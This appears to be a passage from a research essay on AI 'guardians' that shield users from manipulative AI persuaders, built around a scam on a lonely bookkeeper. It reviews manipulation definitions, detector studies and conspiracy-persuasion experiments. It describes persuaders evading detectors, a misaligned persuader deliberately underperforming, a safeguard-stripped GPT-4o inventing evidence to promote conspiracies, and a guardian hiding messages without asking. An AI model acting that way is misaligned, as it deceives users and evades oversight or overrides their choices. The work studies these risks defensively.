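A system has intent, in their sense, if people can understand its behaviour as the result of planning how to reach an objective, whether or not it is conscious. One test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. The guardian has no access to the persuader's internals, but it could try a crude version of this test by suggesting that the bookkeeper offer to give through the charity's official website. An honest fundraiser would welcome the offer, whereas a fraudster would make excuses to avoid the website. An AI persuader that expected the test could agree and wait for a better opportunity, so passing would be only weak evidence of honesty.

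Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm depends on whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted. This is easy to judge for the £400 but contentious for political opinions, because people change their minds without any AI and disagree about which changes count as harm. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would make a tutoring program manipulative for trying to improve its students' beliefs about mathematics.

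A guardian can't get most of this information. It can rarely find out who trained the persuader or what behavior its training rewarded, and it can measure the harm only after the user has lost the money.

### Harmful process and harmful outcome

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, offer a definition that suits a machine better, because much of it concerns the text. They call persuasion rational if it provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative if it exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine a person's ability to decide.

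They then separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to someone's autonomy or reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm is the harm that results from the changed belief or action, and rational persuasion can cause it too. For example, someone might follow excellent advice to serve a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

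Focusing on the process lets a detector act before the outcome. The researchers list mechanisms and the conversational features that go with them, which a program could search for. They list flattery and a show of shared interests under building rapport, for instance, and fearmongering and gaslighting under manipulative strategies. But the rapport features fit nearly every message the organiser sent in his first five weeks, and they fit a real friend's messages just as well. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that manipulation and legitimate persuasion are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

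The list also includes cherry-picking, which covers the crash stories. A detector cannot recognize it from the stories alone, because they mislead by leaving out millions of safe flights. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark for this sort of selective talk, gives its human auditors a packet of evidence along with each conversation. A guardian would have to find that evidence itself. Forethought (2026) proposes a similar tool called "rhetoric highlighting", which would mark sentences that persuade but mislead, or that misrepresent the work they cite.

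| Definition | Lung photograph | One hungry girl | True crash stories | What the guardian has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Legitimate, since aim and method are plain | Unclear, since only the aim is plain | Manipulative, since the sender conceals the selection | What the sender wants, and what the user thinks he wants |
| Faulty mental state | Legitimate if the fear fits the risk | Legitimate if pity brings no false belief | Manipulative, since it leaves a false belief | What the user now believes and feels, and what the facts support |
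| Four dimensions | Deliberate, but neither covert nor harmful | Deliberate and partly covert, with little harm | Deliberate and covert, with harm that depends on the trip | How the sender's training rewarded it, and how it reacts to a refusal |
| Process and outcome | A fear appeal with a good outcome | A mental shortcut, usually with a good outcome | Harmful process, whatever the outcome | What the text contains and what it omits |

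A detector that relied only on a list of suspect features would flag the lung photograph for its appeal to fear and let the crash stories through.

### The legal test

The European Union has written its own definition into law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only under certain conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The final text differs little from the 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote.

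*Strengthening the EU AI Act* interprets the Act's word "purposefully" in terms of incentive, intent and covertness, to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines do not apply the Act's ban on manipulation to ordinary persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, the guidelines do apply it to systems that learn manipulative techniques without their makers intending it.

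None of the three hard cases would normally meet the requirement of significant harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how manipulative the company's models are, sets a lower threshold. The researchers could not ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers, and they argue that small harms to many individuals can add up to a large one for society. A guardian also needs a low threshold, because it has to warn the bookkeeper before she loses her money or gets into legal trouble over her account. Under the legal standard, the organiser's messages become a clear case only after that harm has occurred.

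### Davidson's scheme for finding the techniques

In *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposes a way to build a detector without first settling on a definition of manipulation. One AI would discover what misleads people, and another would learn to spot it. Davidson mainly wanted to protect the people who train and supervise AI systems, but he also wanted detectors to monitor ordinary chatbots, which is close to what a protective AI advisor would do.

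1. People assemble statements, about half of them true, whose truth they know but their listeners probably do not.
2. In a sealed environment, developers train a persuader to convince listeners of whichever statement it draws. It earns a reward whenever the listener believes the statement, so it will learn to manipulate if manipulation works.
3. Another AI, the analyser, goes through the conversations and names the techniques it finds, with criteria clear enough for a person to check.
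4. The developers train a detector to recognise each technique, and people check random samples of its work.
5. The persuader trains again, but now the detector warns the listeners. The persuader has to find new techniques, and the analyser adds these to the list. The cycle repeats until nothing new turns up.
6. The developers release the detector and keep the persuader locked away.

The detector would also learn how strongly each technique points to a falsehood. Suppose a technique appears in 60% of arguments for false statements and 20% of arguments for true ones. It is then three times as likely to appear when the statement is false, so a listener who initially thought the statement equally likely to be true or false should put the chance that it is true at 25%.

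Davidson distinguishes asymmetric persuasion techniques, which work much better for true claims than for false ones, from symmetric techniques, which work about equally well for both. Careful deduction is asymmetric because an argument for a false conclusion has a faulty step or premise that the listener may catch, whereas flattery works about as well whether or not the claim is true.

He expects the training to settle into an equilibrium. Once the detector recognises truth-favouring techniques, an honest persuader gains by using them, because they are the best way to show that it is telling the truth, and by dropping truth-neutral techniques, which now set off warnings. A dishonest persuader cannot use truth-favouring techniques, so it imitates them. This leaves a race between the persuader's ability to fake good arguments and the detector's ability to recognise fakes.

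Under this scheme the charity would do better to lead with its audited accounts, since a moving story about one child works as well for a badly run charity as for a good one. The health agency would lead with its figures and could keep the photograph as illustration. The scheme is harder to apply to the crash stories. Choosing convenient examples is a truth-neutral technique, but Davidson admits that the scheme would struggle with influence that works by leaving things out, such as an AI that never says anything good about a group it wants to undermine. Researchers could catch this by collecting thousands of the system's answers and checking them for bias, but one person's guardian sees only that person's conversations.

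The equilibrium also depends on the persuader's reward. Davidson assumes that the persuader tries to do well only in the current conversation. If it also cared about later conversations, it might avoid truth-favouring techniques even when telling the truth, so that the detector never learned to expect them. Developers can train a persuader to care only about the current conversation, but nobody can impose this on the organiser, who spends five weeks on friendly and mostly truthful conversation so that one lie will work in the sixth week.

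Current evidence suggests that manipulators who imitate legitimate persuasion start with an advantage. The most persuasive method Hackenburg and colleagues tested was packing messages with claims, which looks like good argument even when many of the claims are false. But their participants had no help checking the claims, which Davidson's detector is meant to provide.

Davidson notes that some techniques may be too tied to one situation to show up in training, or too subtle for people to understand. A misaligned persuader might also guess the purpose of the exercise and deliberately perform badly. He thinks the scheme might let people supervise AI systems trained with a hundred times as much effective computing power as those they could otherwise supervise, but he doubts it would work for a superintelligent one.

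A more troubling objection is that a list of techniques that reliably mislead people is itself dangerous. Davidson acknowledges that the research could do harm if the list leaked before defences were in place, and he calls it "gain of function" research, the term for experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Critics ask who could be trusted with the results, since criminals, advertisers and autocrats would all want them. They also doubt that anyone could train the public to resist the techniques without revealing them, and people who did not yet have the training or the software would be exposed.

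The risk depends on what the list contains. Fraudsters already know most of the techniques of current fraud, and the romance-scam compounds work from written scripts. The danger comes from techniques that only the trained persuader has found. Some critics argue that people evolved while deceiving and resisting one another, so any trick that works on nearly everyone probably takes more than human skill to perform. If they are right, a leaked list would help other AI systems more than human swindlers. Releasing only the detector reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because anyone with a copy can test which messages it flags.

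### How well models recognise manipulation

Researchers usually test a detector by comparing its labels with people's. In the most thorough recent attempt, by DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either talk to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or health supplements, or read cards on the same subjects. The researchers told the model to promote one option, and in some conversations they also told it to use manipulative techniques.

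A separate language model checked the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against an outside group, making users doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not.

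On clear examples labelled by university experts, the detector was right 94.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% on a harder set, which the researchers built mostly from replies that an earlier version of the detector had flagged. That set included borderline cases but no obviously innocent ones. In a small further check, experts' labels barely agreed with the detector's (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) and agreed with laypeople's no more than chance would produce (−0.046). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

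Several other studies report similar difficulties. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored conversations in which a chatbot pursued a hidden incentive. *CogManip* (2026) compared an AI judge with human annotators on longer dialogues. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) hired 247 people to label conversations between AI agents, and *CLAIM* (2025) used courtroom dialogues. The experts in *DECOR* (2026), by contrast, labelled deception, which is a narrower idea than manipulation. In the table, alpha and kappa both measure agreement beyond chance.

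| Work | What people labelled | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Manipulation from 1 to 5, in 17 conversations | Same score 35% of the time; alpha 0.61 | Correlation 0.57 |
| *CogManip* | Total manipulation score, in 1,680 dialogues | Scoring habits differed widely | Correlation 0.46 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Four mechanisms of influence between AI agents | 68%; kappa 0.27 | Higher than between people |
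| *CLAIM* | Eleven techniques, in 100 courtroom dialogues | Alpha 0.41 | |
| *DECOR* | Deception in an AI model's responses | Kappa 0.55 to 0.93, depending on the subject | |

People agree fairly well about what counts as deception but much less about what counts as manipulation, probably because deception involves a falsehood they can check. This limits how well any detector can perform, or at least how well anyone can show it performs. If two careful people disagree on about a third of cases, a detector that matches one of them on 70% of cases may be doing as well as the labels allow. *CogManip* presents a correlation of 0.46 between its AI judge's scores and human scores as strong evidence that the judge is reliable, but a correlation of that size means the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones.

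Some benchmarks are also easier than real life. *CLAIM* aimed to keep only examples on which most labellers agreed. That is sensible for training, but it removes the kind of message a guardian would most need help with. The disagreements in *Inter-Agent Influence* show what such messages look like. Its AI scorer counted it as manipulation to reframe a finding, and as social engineering to make a decision visible to managers. People rejected about a third of the scorer's judgements in these categories and in one called "commitment", compared with about a fifth in the others.

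Another problem with counting cues is that more cues do not always mean more influence. In the DeepMind experiments, the model told to manipulate used far more of them than the model given only a goal, but it was often no better at changing people's minds or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, while attacks on outsiders and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations come only from the policy conversations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Still, a detector tuned to fear and guilt might mostly catch the less effective attempts.

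Asking a detector the narrower question of whose interests a piece of advice serves may work better than asking whether its tone is manipulative. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, human raters and an AI judge both scored how far the chatbot pursued a hidden incentive. Conversations with a planted incentive averaged 4.54 out of 5 and the others 1.42, with almost no overlap. The result supports the narrower question, though the sample was tiny.

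### Why most warnings would be wrong

Even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, because manipulative messages are rare. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of honest messages. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 19,980, so only about 4.5% of its flags would be correct. Someone who receives 50 messages a day would see about one flag a day, and a correct one roughly every three weeks.

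Catching more of the manipulation would hardly help. Even if the detector missed nothing, only 4.8% of its flags would be correct, and the rest would be on honest messages. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

The DeepMind figures show that a detector can do well in a test and still be wrong about most of the messages it flags in an inbox. On the clear examples, 92.8% of the detector's flags were right, and it caught 93.8% of the manipulative cases. If these figures and the accuracy of 94.8% describe one pooled set, about 39% of the examples were manipulative, and the detector wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the rest. At those rates, in an inbox where 1 message in 1,000 is manipulative, only about 2% of its flags would be right.

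A guardian can improve on this by applying the detector selectively. A flag from the 95% detector multiplies the odds of manipulation by 95 divided by 2, or 47.5. For an ordinary message, this turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 1 to 21. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 20 first payments to someone the user has never met is fraudulent. The same flag would then turn odds of 1 to 19 into 2.5 to 1, a 71% chance of fraud. So a guardian that stays quiet during the gardening conversation but closely checks the request for £400 could be right in most of its warnings, even with an imperfect detector.

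Combining two checks also helps. If an ordinary message also failed a second, equally accurate test, the chance that it was manipulative would rise from 4.5% to about 69%, provided the two tests made mistakes independently. A second language model reading the same friendly messages would probably misjudge the same ones. A call to the charity's published number would be a much better second test, because the organiser does not control who answers.

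## Whether conversation with an AI corrects false beliefs

Suppose the bookkeeper calls the charity's published number and is told that nobody there knows the organiser. She has talked to him almost every day for weeks, so she may decide that whoever answered was new or badly informed. To protect her, a guardian now has to change her mind about something she already believes. Psychologists once thought this was unlikely to work, at least with the beliefs they considered most stubborn, such as conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by the powerful. Many thought that people believe these theories because they meet a need for control, certainty or uniqueness, so contrary facts should make little difference.

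### The 2024 experiment

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this view on 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely the sentence was to be true. The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50.

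The model then tried to argue the participant out of the theory. Its prompt contained the person's reasons and rating, so it could answer their particular evidence. After three exchanges, which took 8.4 minutes on average, the participant rated the same sentence again. A control group, about 40% of the sample, talked to the model about the American medical system, cats and dogs, or firefighters. The researchers told everyone that they were talking to an AI.

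In the first of two studies, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers again asked the people who had discussed their theory, after ten days and after two months, their belief had not recovered. Earlier interventions had achieved less. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports a meta-analysis in which fact-checking and alternative explanations reduced such beliefs only modestly. Dollman (2025), who replicated the 2024 study in *Debunkbot Analysis*, points out that earlier researchers mostly had to show everyone the same text.

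Most people still believed their theory after an average drop of about 20%. In the first study, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three quarters still thought it at least as likely to be true as false. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, and the margin of error nearly reached zero. People who trusted AI and institutions more changed their minds more. Two months is also not very long, since the political shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded by ten months.

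A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and the other as misleading. An AI advisor should also leave true beliefs alone. About 1% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra mind-control programme, and the conversations did not reduce their belief. This result is encouraging, but it rests on a couple of dozen people.

The journal *Science* later attached a warning to the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had found a mismatch between the screening rules in their article and those in their code, as well as a coding error that had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected data under the article's title. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, and the researchers still report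 a drop in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. More precise figures, such as the 16.8 points, predate the correction and may change a little. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The finding looks sound, although most of the published follow-up work comes from the same small circle of researchers.

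### Evidence as the active ingredient

The conversations could have worked because people liked having someone patient to talk to, or because they trusted a machine to be neutral. *Just the facts* (2025), by the same researchers as the 2024 study, compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 participants. Belief fell when the AI announced that it meant to change people's minds, when participants had to debate it, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered facts without trying to persuade. Belief did not fall when the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without using counterevidence. An analysis of the AI's tactics found that only those based on reasoning helped explain why people changed their minds.

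A guardian could therefore be open about what it is trying to do, but it would also need evidence. "Be careful with this man" gives the bookkeeper nothing to weigh against five weeks of friendly messages. The guardian would have to check before it could offer useful evidence, such as "The charity has no shipment waiting and no volunteer by that name."

Trust in the AI seems to matter less. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk to GPT-4o about a doubtful belief. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert, and they made the model sound more human in half of the versions. Neither change made a detectable difference. Of those told to expect an expert, 45% later described the other party in terms that clearly meant a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The results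 were the same when the researchers left out people who had guessed correctly.

That experiment also covered ordinary unfounded beliefs, such as pseudoscience. Confidence in these fell by only 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories, and there was no control group talking about something else. The smaller drop matters for a guardian because a belief that a shipment is waiting at a port is closer to an ordinary mistake than to a theory about who killed Kennedy. Nobody seems to know why confidence in ordinary beliefs fell less.

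The AI label may even be a handicap. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite people perceiving them as AI. Active suspicion does more damage. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), people who came to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive when it corrected their misconceptions, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. An organiser could attack the guardian's influence in advance with one sentence, by remarking in week three that these guardian programs are run by people who dislike small charities.

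### Prejudice, elections and events still unfolding

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a hard test because they are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues published by the Anti-Defamation League, studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one. Some discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some discussed working from home with the same model, and some only read a label calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the conversation about working from home and by 9.3 points more than the label. The label therefore lowered belief by only about 4 points more than the conversation about working from home. Salvi and colleagues similarly found that a "Sponsored" tag had little effect in their bookshop.

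The same experiment shows why a fixed list of rebuttals tends to fail. Of the claims that participants made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, 60% were each made by only one person. A leaflet that answered the most common arguments would have missed most of what these people believed.

Among participants who argued with the AI, average belief fell from 82 before the conversation to 67 straight after it. About five weeks later it was 70, so 80% of the drop remained. But the control group's belief had also fallen by then, so Rabb and colleagues used a stricter measure and concluded that 49% of the effect remained. Attitudes towards Jews did not improve overall, although they did improve among the 266 participants whose attitudes were unfavourable at the start. The effect on belief was weaker among the most conspiratorial participants.

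Claims of election fraud are another test, since they are tied to party loyalty. Among participants in the 2024 study who believed that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, the conversation lowered belief by about 11 points. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues likewise report in *Dialogues on Democracy* that AI conversations tailored to a person's beliefs reduce election denial. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that accurate information raised Republicans' confidence in elections, which earlier studies had failed to change. But in a 2026 experiment described below, the AI's attempt to refute election manipulation lowered belief by only 5.6 points among the few participants who picked that topic, a drop that could easily be chance.

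A personal AI advisor will usually have to deal with claims that are only weeks old, without the decades of rebuttals available for most old conspiracy theories. The nearest evidence comes from two experiments run within days or weeks of the events they concerned, the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. As New Atlas reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 1,514 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about one of these events talked to a Google Gemini model, read a fact sheet with 15 cited items, or chatted about cats and dogs. The conversation lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the chat about pets, and it was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet.

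That is roughly half the effect found for established theories. When few facts were available, the model mostly warned against jumping to conclusions and asked people to question their evidence. The bookkeeper's guardian would have an easier task in one respect, because it is easy to find out whether a charity employs someone, while a gunman's motives may take months to establish.

The effects of these conversations may also carry over to new situations. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a follow-up with participants in the Trump experiment after a second attempt on his life two months later. New Atlas reports that those who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was inconclusive. There is little evidence that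 talking a bookkeeper out of believing one fraud would make them warier of the next.

### The same method used to promote falsehoods

A model that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory may also be able to talk them into one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. GPT-4o was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and the participant could send up to ten messages.

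The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove its safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The second used the standard model that OpenAI offers to developers. In the third, the standard model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. An AI fact-checker scored the model's claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100.

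| Model (participants) | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | Accuracy of claims, for | Accuracy of claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (1,092) | +13.7 points | −12.1 points | 70 | 79 |
| Standard GPT-4o (814) | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 77 | 89 |
| Standard GPT-4o, truthful arguments only (818) | +4.8 points | −11.2 points | 90 | 91 |

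In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at refuting it. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference to how readily GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, though newer models may well refuse more often. In one conversation about aircraft supposedly spraying chemicals to control people's behaviour, the model without safeguards cited classified documents and laboratory findings of metals in the air. The participant's belief rose from 49% to 99%, and they wrote that everyone needed to stand up and help.

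Refutation moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 8% for promotion, but promotion moved more people by a small amount. So the model persuaded many participants that a theory might have something to it, and a smaller number to abandon one. The balance also depends on the participants, who all started near the middle of the scale, with as much room to move up as down. The experiment therefore does not show that a firm belief is as easy to remove as a tentative one is to create.

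Participants also liked the misleading AI better. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it told them more that was new to them. They found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. They judged both versions about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that one reason is that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them. This is another reason for a guardian not to learn from its user's ratings, because after an argument about the shipment the bookkeeper would probably rate the organiser higher.

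In the third experiment, which has the most practical importance, the model was told to be truthful. It became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as good at refuting them. In roughly 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, its opening reply did not really do so. In a review of 60 such conversations, the model often started out in favour of the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by about 14 points. Even when the model did promote the theory, its effect was 67% smaller than the standard model's. In Tom Davidson's terms, arguing from evidence became a truth-favouring technique only once the model had to keep to accurate claims.

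A guardian can therefore restrict itself to accurate claims and lose little or no effectiveness. Only a persuader's developer or operator can impose the same restriction on it, which helps with a commercial chatbot whose provider cooperates but not with the organiser.

The bookkeeper's guardian could still check the organiser's claims and strike out the false ones, which might have a similar effect. The evidence on this seems to conflict. False claims persuaded no better than true ones in the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, but in the conspiracy experiments, keeping the model to the truth removed more than half of its effect. This is probably because both sides of a policy dispute have plenty of true things to say, while the case for a conspiracy theory usually depends on something false. A guardian's fact-checking would then protect its user best against claims that are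 simply untrue, such as the waiting shipment, and least where the facts are mixed, as with an investment or a political cause. However, nobody has tested striking false sentences out of someone else's message, which is not the same as making the author rewrite it.

Even the truthful model raised belief by 4.8 points, mostly through paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. It picked suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side so that they seemed to imply something false. Across all three experiments, promotion raised belief by 8 to 13 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A program that checks sentences one at a time does not detect paltering. The organiser could palter too, using a real famine, charity and port.

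### Correction after the fact

Before participants left, the researchers corrected the new beliefs of those whom the AI had argued towards a theory. They first told these participants on screen that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and checked that they had understood. A second AI then received the first AI's instructions and the transcript of its conversation, and rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one.

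In the first experiment, a corrective conversation lowered belief by 17.7 points, leaving participants nearly 6 points below where they had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 14.6 points, to about 3 points below the start. Someone who has just acquired a false belief from an AI can therefore lose it in a single conversation, and may end up more sceptical than before.

A guardian would rarely have such favourable conditions. It could have the transcript, since it reads its user's messages, but the experimenters also told participants outright that the first AI had misled them. Every misled participant got both this announcement and the rebuttal, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Some may also have lowered their rating by more than their belief had changed, to avoid looking gullible. And the correction came a quarter of an hour after the lie, before anyone had acted on it.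 The bookkeeper has held her false belief for weeks and paid £400 because of it. She would have to accept that she had lost the money as well as that she was wrong, and the researchers didn't test a case like hers.

### What changes outside the experiment

The people in these studies had agreed to take part, were paid, and knew that they would be asked about their beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand thought it quite unlikely that many committed believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge and worry that some people will see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy. Even with payment, more than 40% of the participants in Boissin and colleagues' experiment dropped out. A guardian has an advantage because its user chose it and sees it every day, but that user may still not want to hear that a friend is a fraud.

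Participants also told the AI what they believed and why. The method depends on this because the model answered each person's own evidence. The bookkeeper has no reason to mention that she believes in the shipment, since to her it is just a fact. A guardian that reads her messages could infer this belief, but her reasons are harder to find. Perhaps she trusts the organiser because he remembered the name of her old firm, or because he once refused a small gift. Rebutting the wrong reason would do little to change her mind. The guardian could ask her, as Branwen's model would, but the question would reveal that it suspects her friend.

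In nearly all of these studies, participants reported their belief by choosing a number on a slider. Researchers often worry that people in such studies report what they think the researchers want, but Rabb and colleagues have a good reply. Participants who only read that their belief was dangerous felt the same pressure and barely changed. The effect on behaviour is less certain. In the 2024 study, participants became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but their intentions to join a protest did not change detectably, and the researchers recorded only intentions. The bookkeeper might still lend the organiser her bank account even if her belief in him fell from 90 to 70.

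During each correction, the participant also heard from only one AI, and the source of the false belief, whether a website or another AI, did not reply. If the bookkeeper told the organiser that her guardian could find no record of him, he would offer an explanation within seconds, and probably a photograph. These experiments tested only whether an AI can correct a belief after the persuader has gone, which is a different task from helping someone while the persuader is still talking.

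The most basic objection is that losing a belief in a conspiracy theory doesn't remove the longings that led to it. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, made this point to Science News in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, comparing a conspiracy theory to junk food: "You eat it, but you're still hungry." Costello, Pennycook and Rand disagree, and they have some evidence. Their participants' belief had not come back after two months, and belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. Neither result would be expected if an unmet need kept producing the belief. But nobody was working to restore the participants' belief, and a need can persist without affecting scores on a scale of belief in conspiracy theories.

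Sutton's point is probably the more important one for the bookkeeper. She wrote to the organiser for five weeks because she lives alone and he asked about her garden, not because she had weighed the evidence about a shipment. A guardian that proved him a fraud would also end her most regular conversation, and her evenings would be just as empty when the next friendly stranger contacted her.

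## When a guardian should step in, and the user's intellectual autonomy

A guardian may have good reason to suspect the organiser weeks before the bookkeeper does. It could respond by doing anything from putting a small note beside his name to blocking his messages. But she is an adult who enjoys writing to him, and people are entitled to misjudge their friends, so even a correct suspicion does not determine how far the guardian may go.

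### Seven ways to intervene

| Intervention | What the guardian does | What she still sees | What she can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Puts "charity has no record of him" beside his name | Everything | She can remove or ignore it |
| Question | Asks, before she pays, whether she has rung the charity | Everything | She can dismiss it |
| Warn | Tells her it thinks he is a fraud, and why | Everything | She can overrule it |
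| Delay | Holds her payment, or his next message, for a day | Everything, a day late | She can wait, but may miss something urgent |
| Hide | Moves his messages to a folder, or condenses them | The short version, or whatever she goes looking for | She can restore them if she knows they exist |
| Block | Refuses the payment or cuts off his account | That something has stopped, if the guardian tells her | Little, unless she changes the settings or pays another way |
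| Alert someone else | Tells a person she chose | Everything he writes, but perhaps not what the guardian told that person | Nothing |

Interventions lower in the table are generally more forceful, but not always harder to undo. An alert leaves all her choices open, but it can't be undone, because the person who receives it will still know about her money and her friend. Hiding a message may be worse than blocking a payment, even though it looks milder, because she can only argue with a decision she knows about. A guardian that hides messages should at least tell her so and keep the originals.

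The guardian in Forethought's sketch can offer to put off a decision, but it never delays, hides or blocks anything on its own. The drawback of this restraint is that the mildest measures seem to be the weakest. In the experiments described earlier, labels had little effect, but limiting an AI persuader's messages to human length and speed reduced its advantage. A guardian could do that only by condensing or delaying messages.

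Delaying a payment does little harm when the guardian is wrong. If 1 in 20 first payments to a stranger is fraudulent, as guessed earlier, and each is for £400, blocking 20 of them saves £400 and stops 19 honest gifts worth £7,600. Holding each for a day while the user rings the charity might prevent half the frauds, which would save £200 on average, and the honest gifts would arrive a day late. Even if other evidence had raised the chance of fraud to 70%, three in every ten blocked payments would be honest.

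The right response also depends on the kind of pressure. If the organiser makes a false claim, the guardian can explain the error. If he threatens her, an explanation will not help much, and the guardian would do better to help her follow whatever plan for threats she made when she was calm.

The two favours the organiser asks for also differ morally. Dworkin (1971), in *Paternalism*, defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's own good. Blocking the £400 gift would fit this definition, but stopping her from passing strangers' money through her account would not, since that money probably belongs to other victims. Dworkin thinks that almost everyone accepts compulsion to prevent harm to others, but that people disagree about compelling someone for their own good. A guardian therefore has a stronger case for blocking the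 bank transfers than the gift, whatever it thinks of her judgement.

### The argument for filtering without asking

Hiding a message also limits what she can find out, which is a separate problem. Philosophers use the term epistemic paternalism for interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to give them truer beliefs. Alvin Goldman opened the modern debate in 1991. His best-known case is a judge who keeps hearsay, past crimes and testimony about a defendant's character from a jury. *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025), by the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, quotes the norm that the judge breaks, which is that anyone who controls the evidence on a question should pass on everything relevant if that is easy to do. Goldman thought breaking this norm could be right when it makes people more likely to reach the truth.

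Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended epistemic paternalism in 2013. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, gives a medical example, a health department that makes doctors use prediction models so that they do not overestimate their own skill. Applied to the organiser, the argument would go like this:

1. His messages will leave the bookkeeper with false beliefs.
2. The guardian can tell this better than she can.
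3. Hiding the messages will make her beliefs more accurate overall.
4. That gain outweighs the interference with her inquiry.
5. Asking her first would defeat the purpose.
6. So the guardian may hide the messages without asking.

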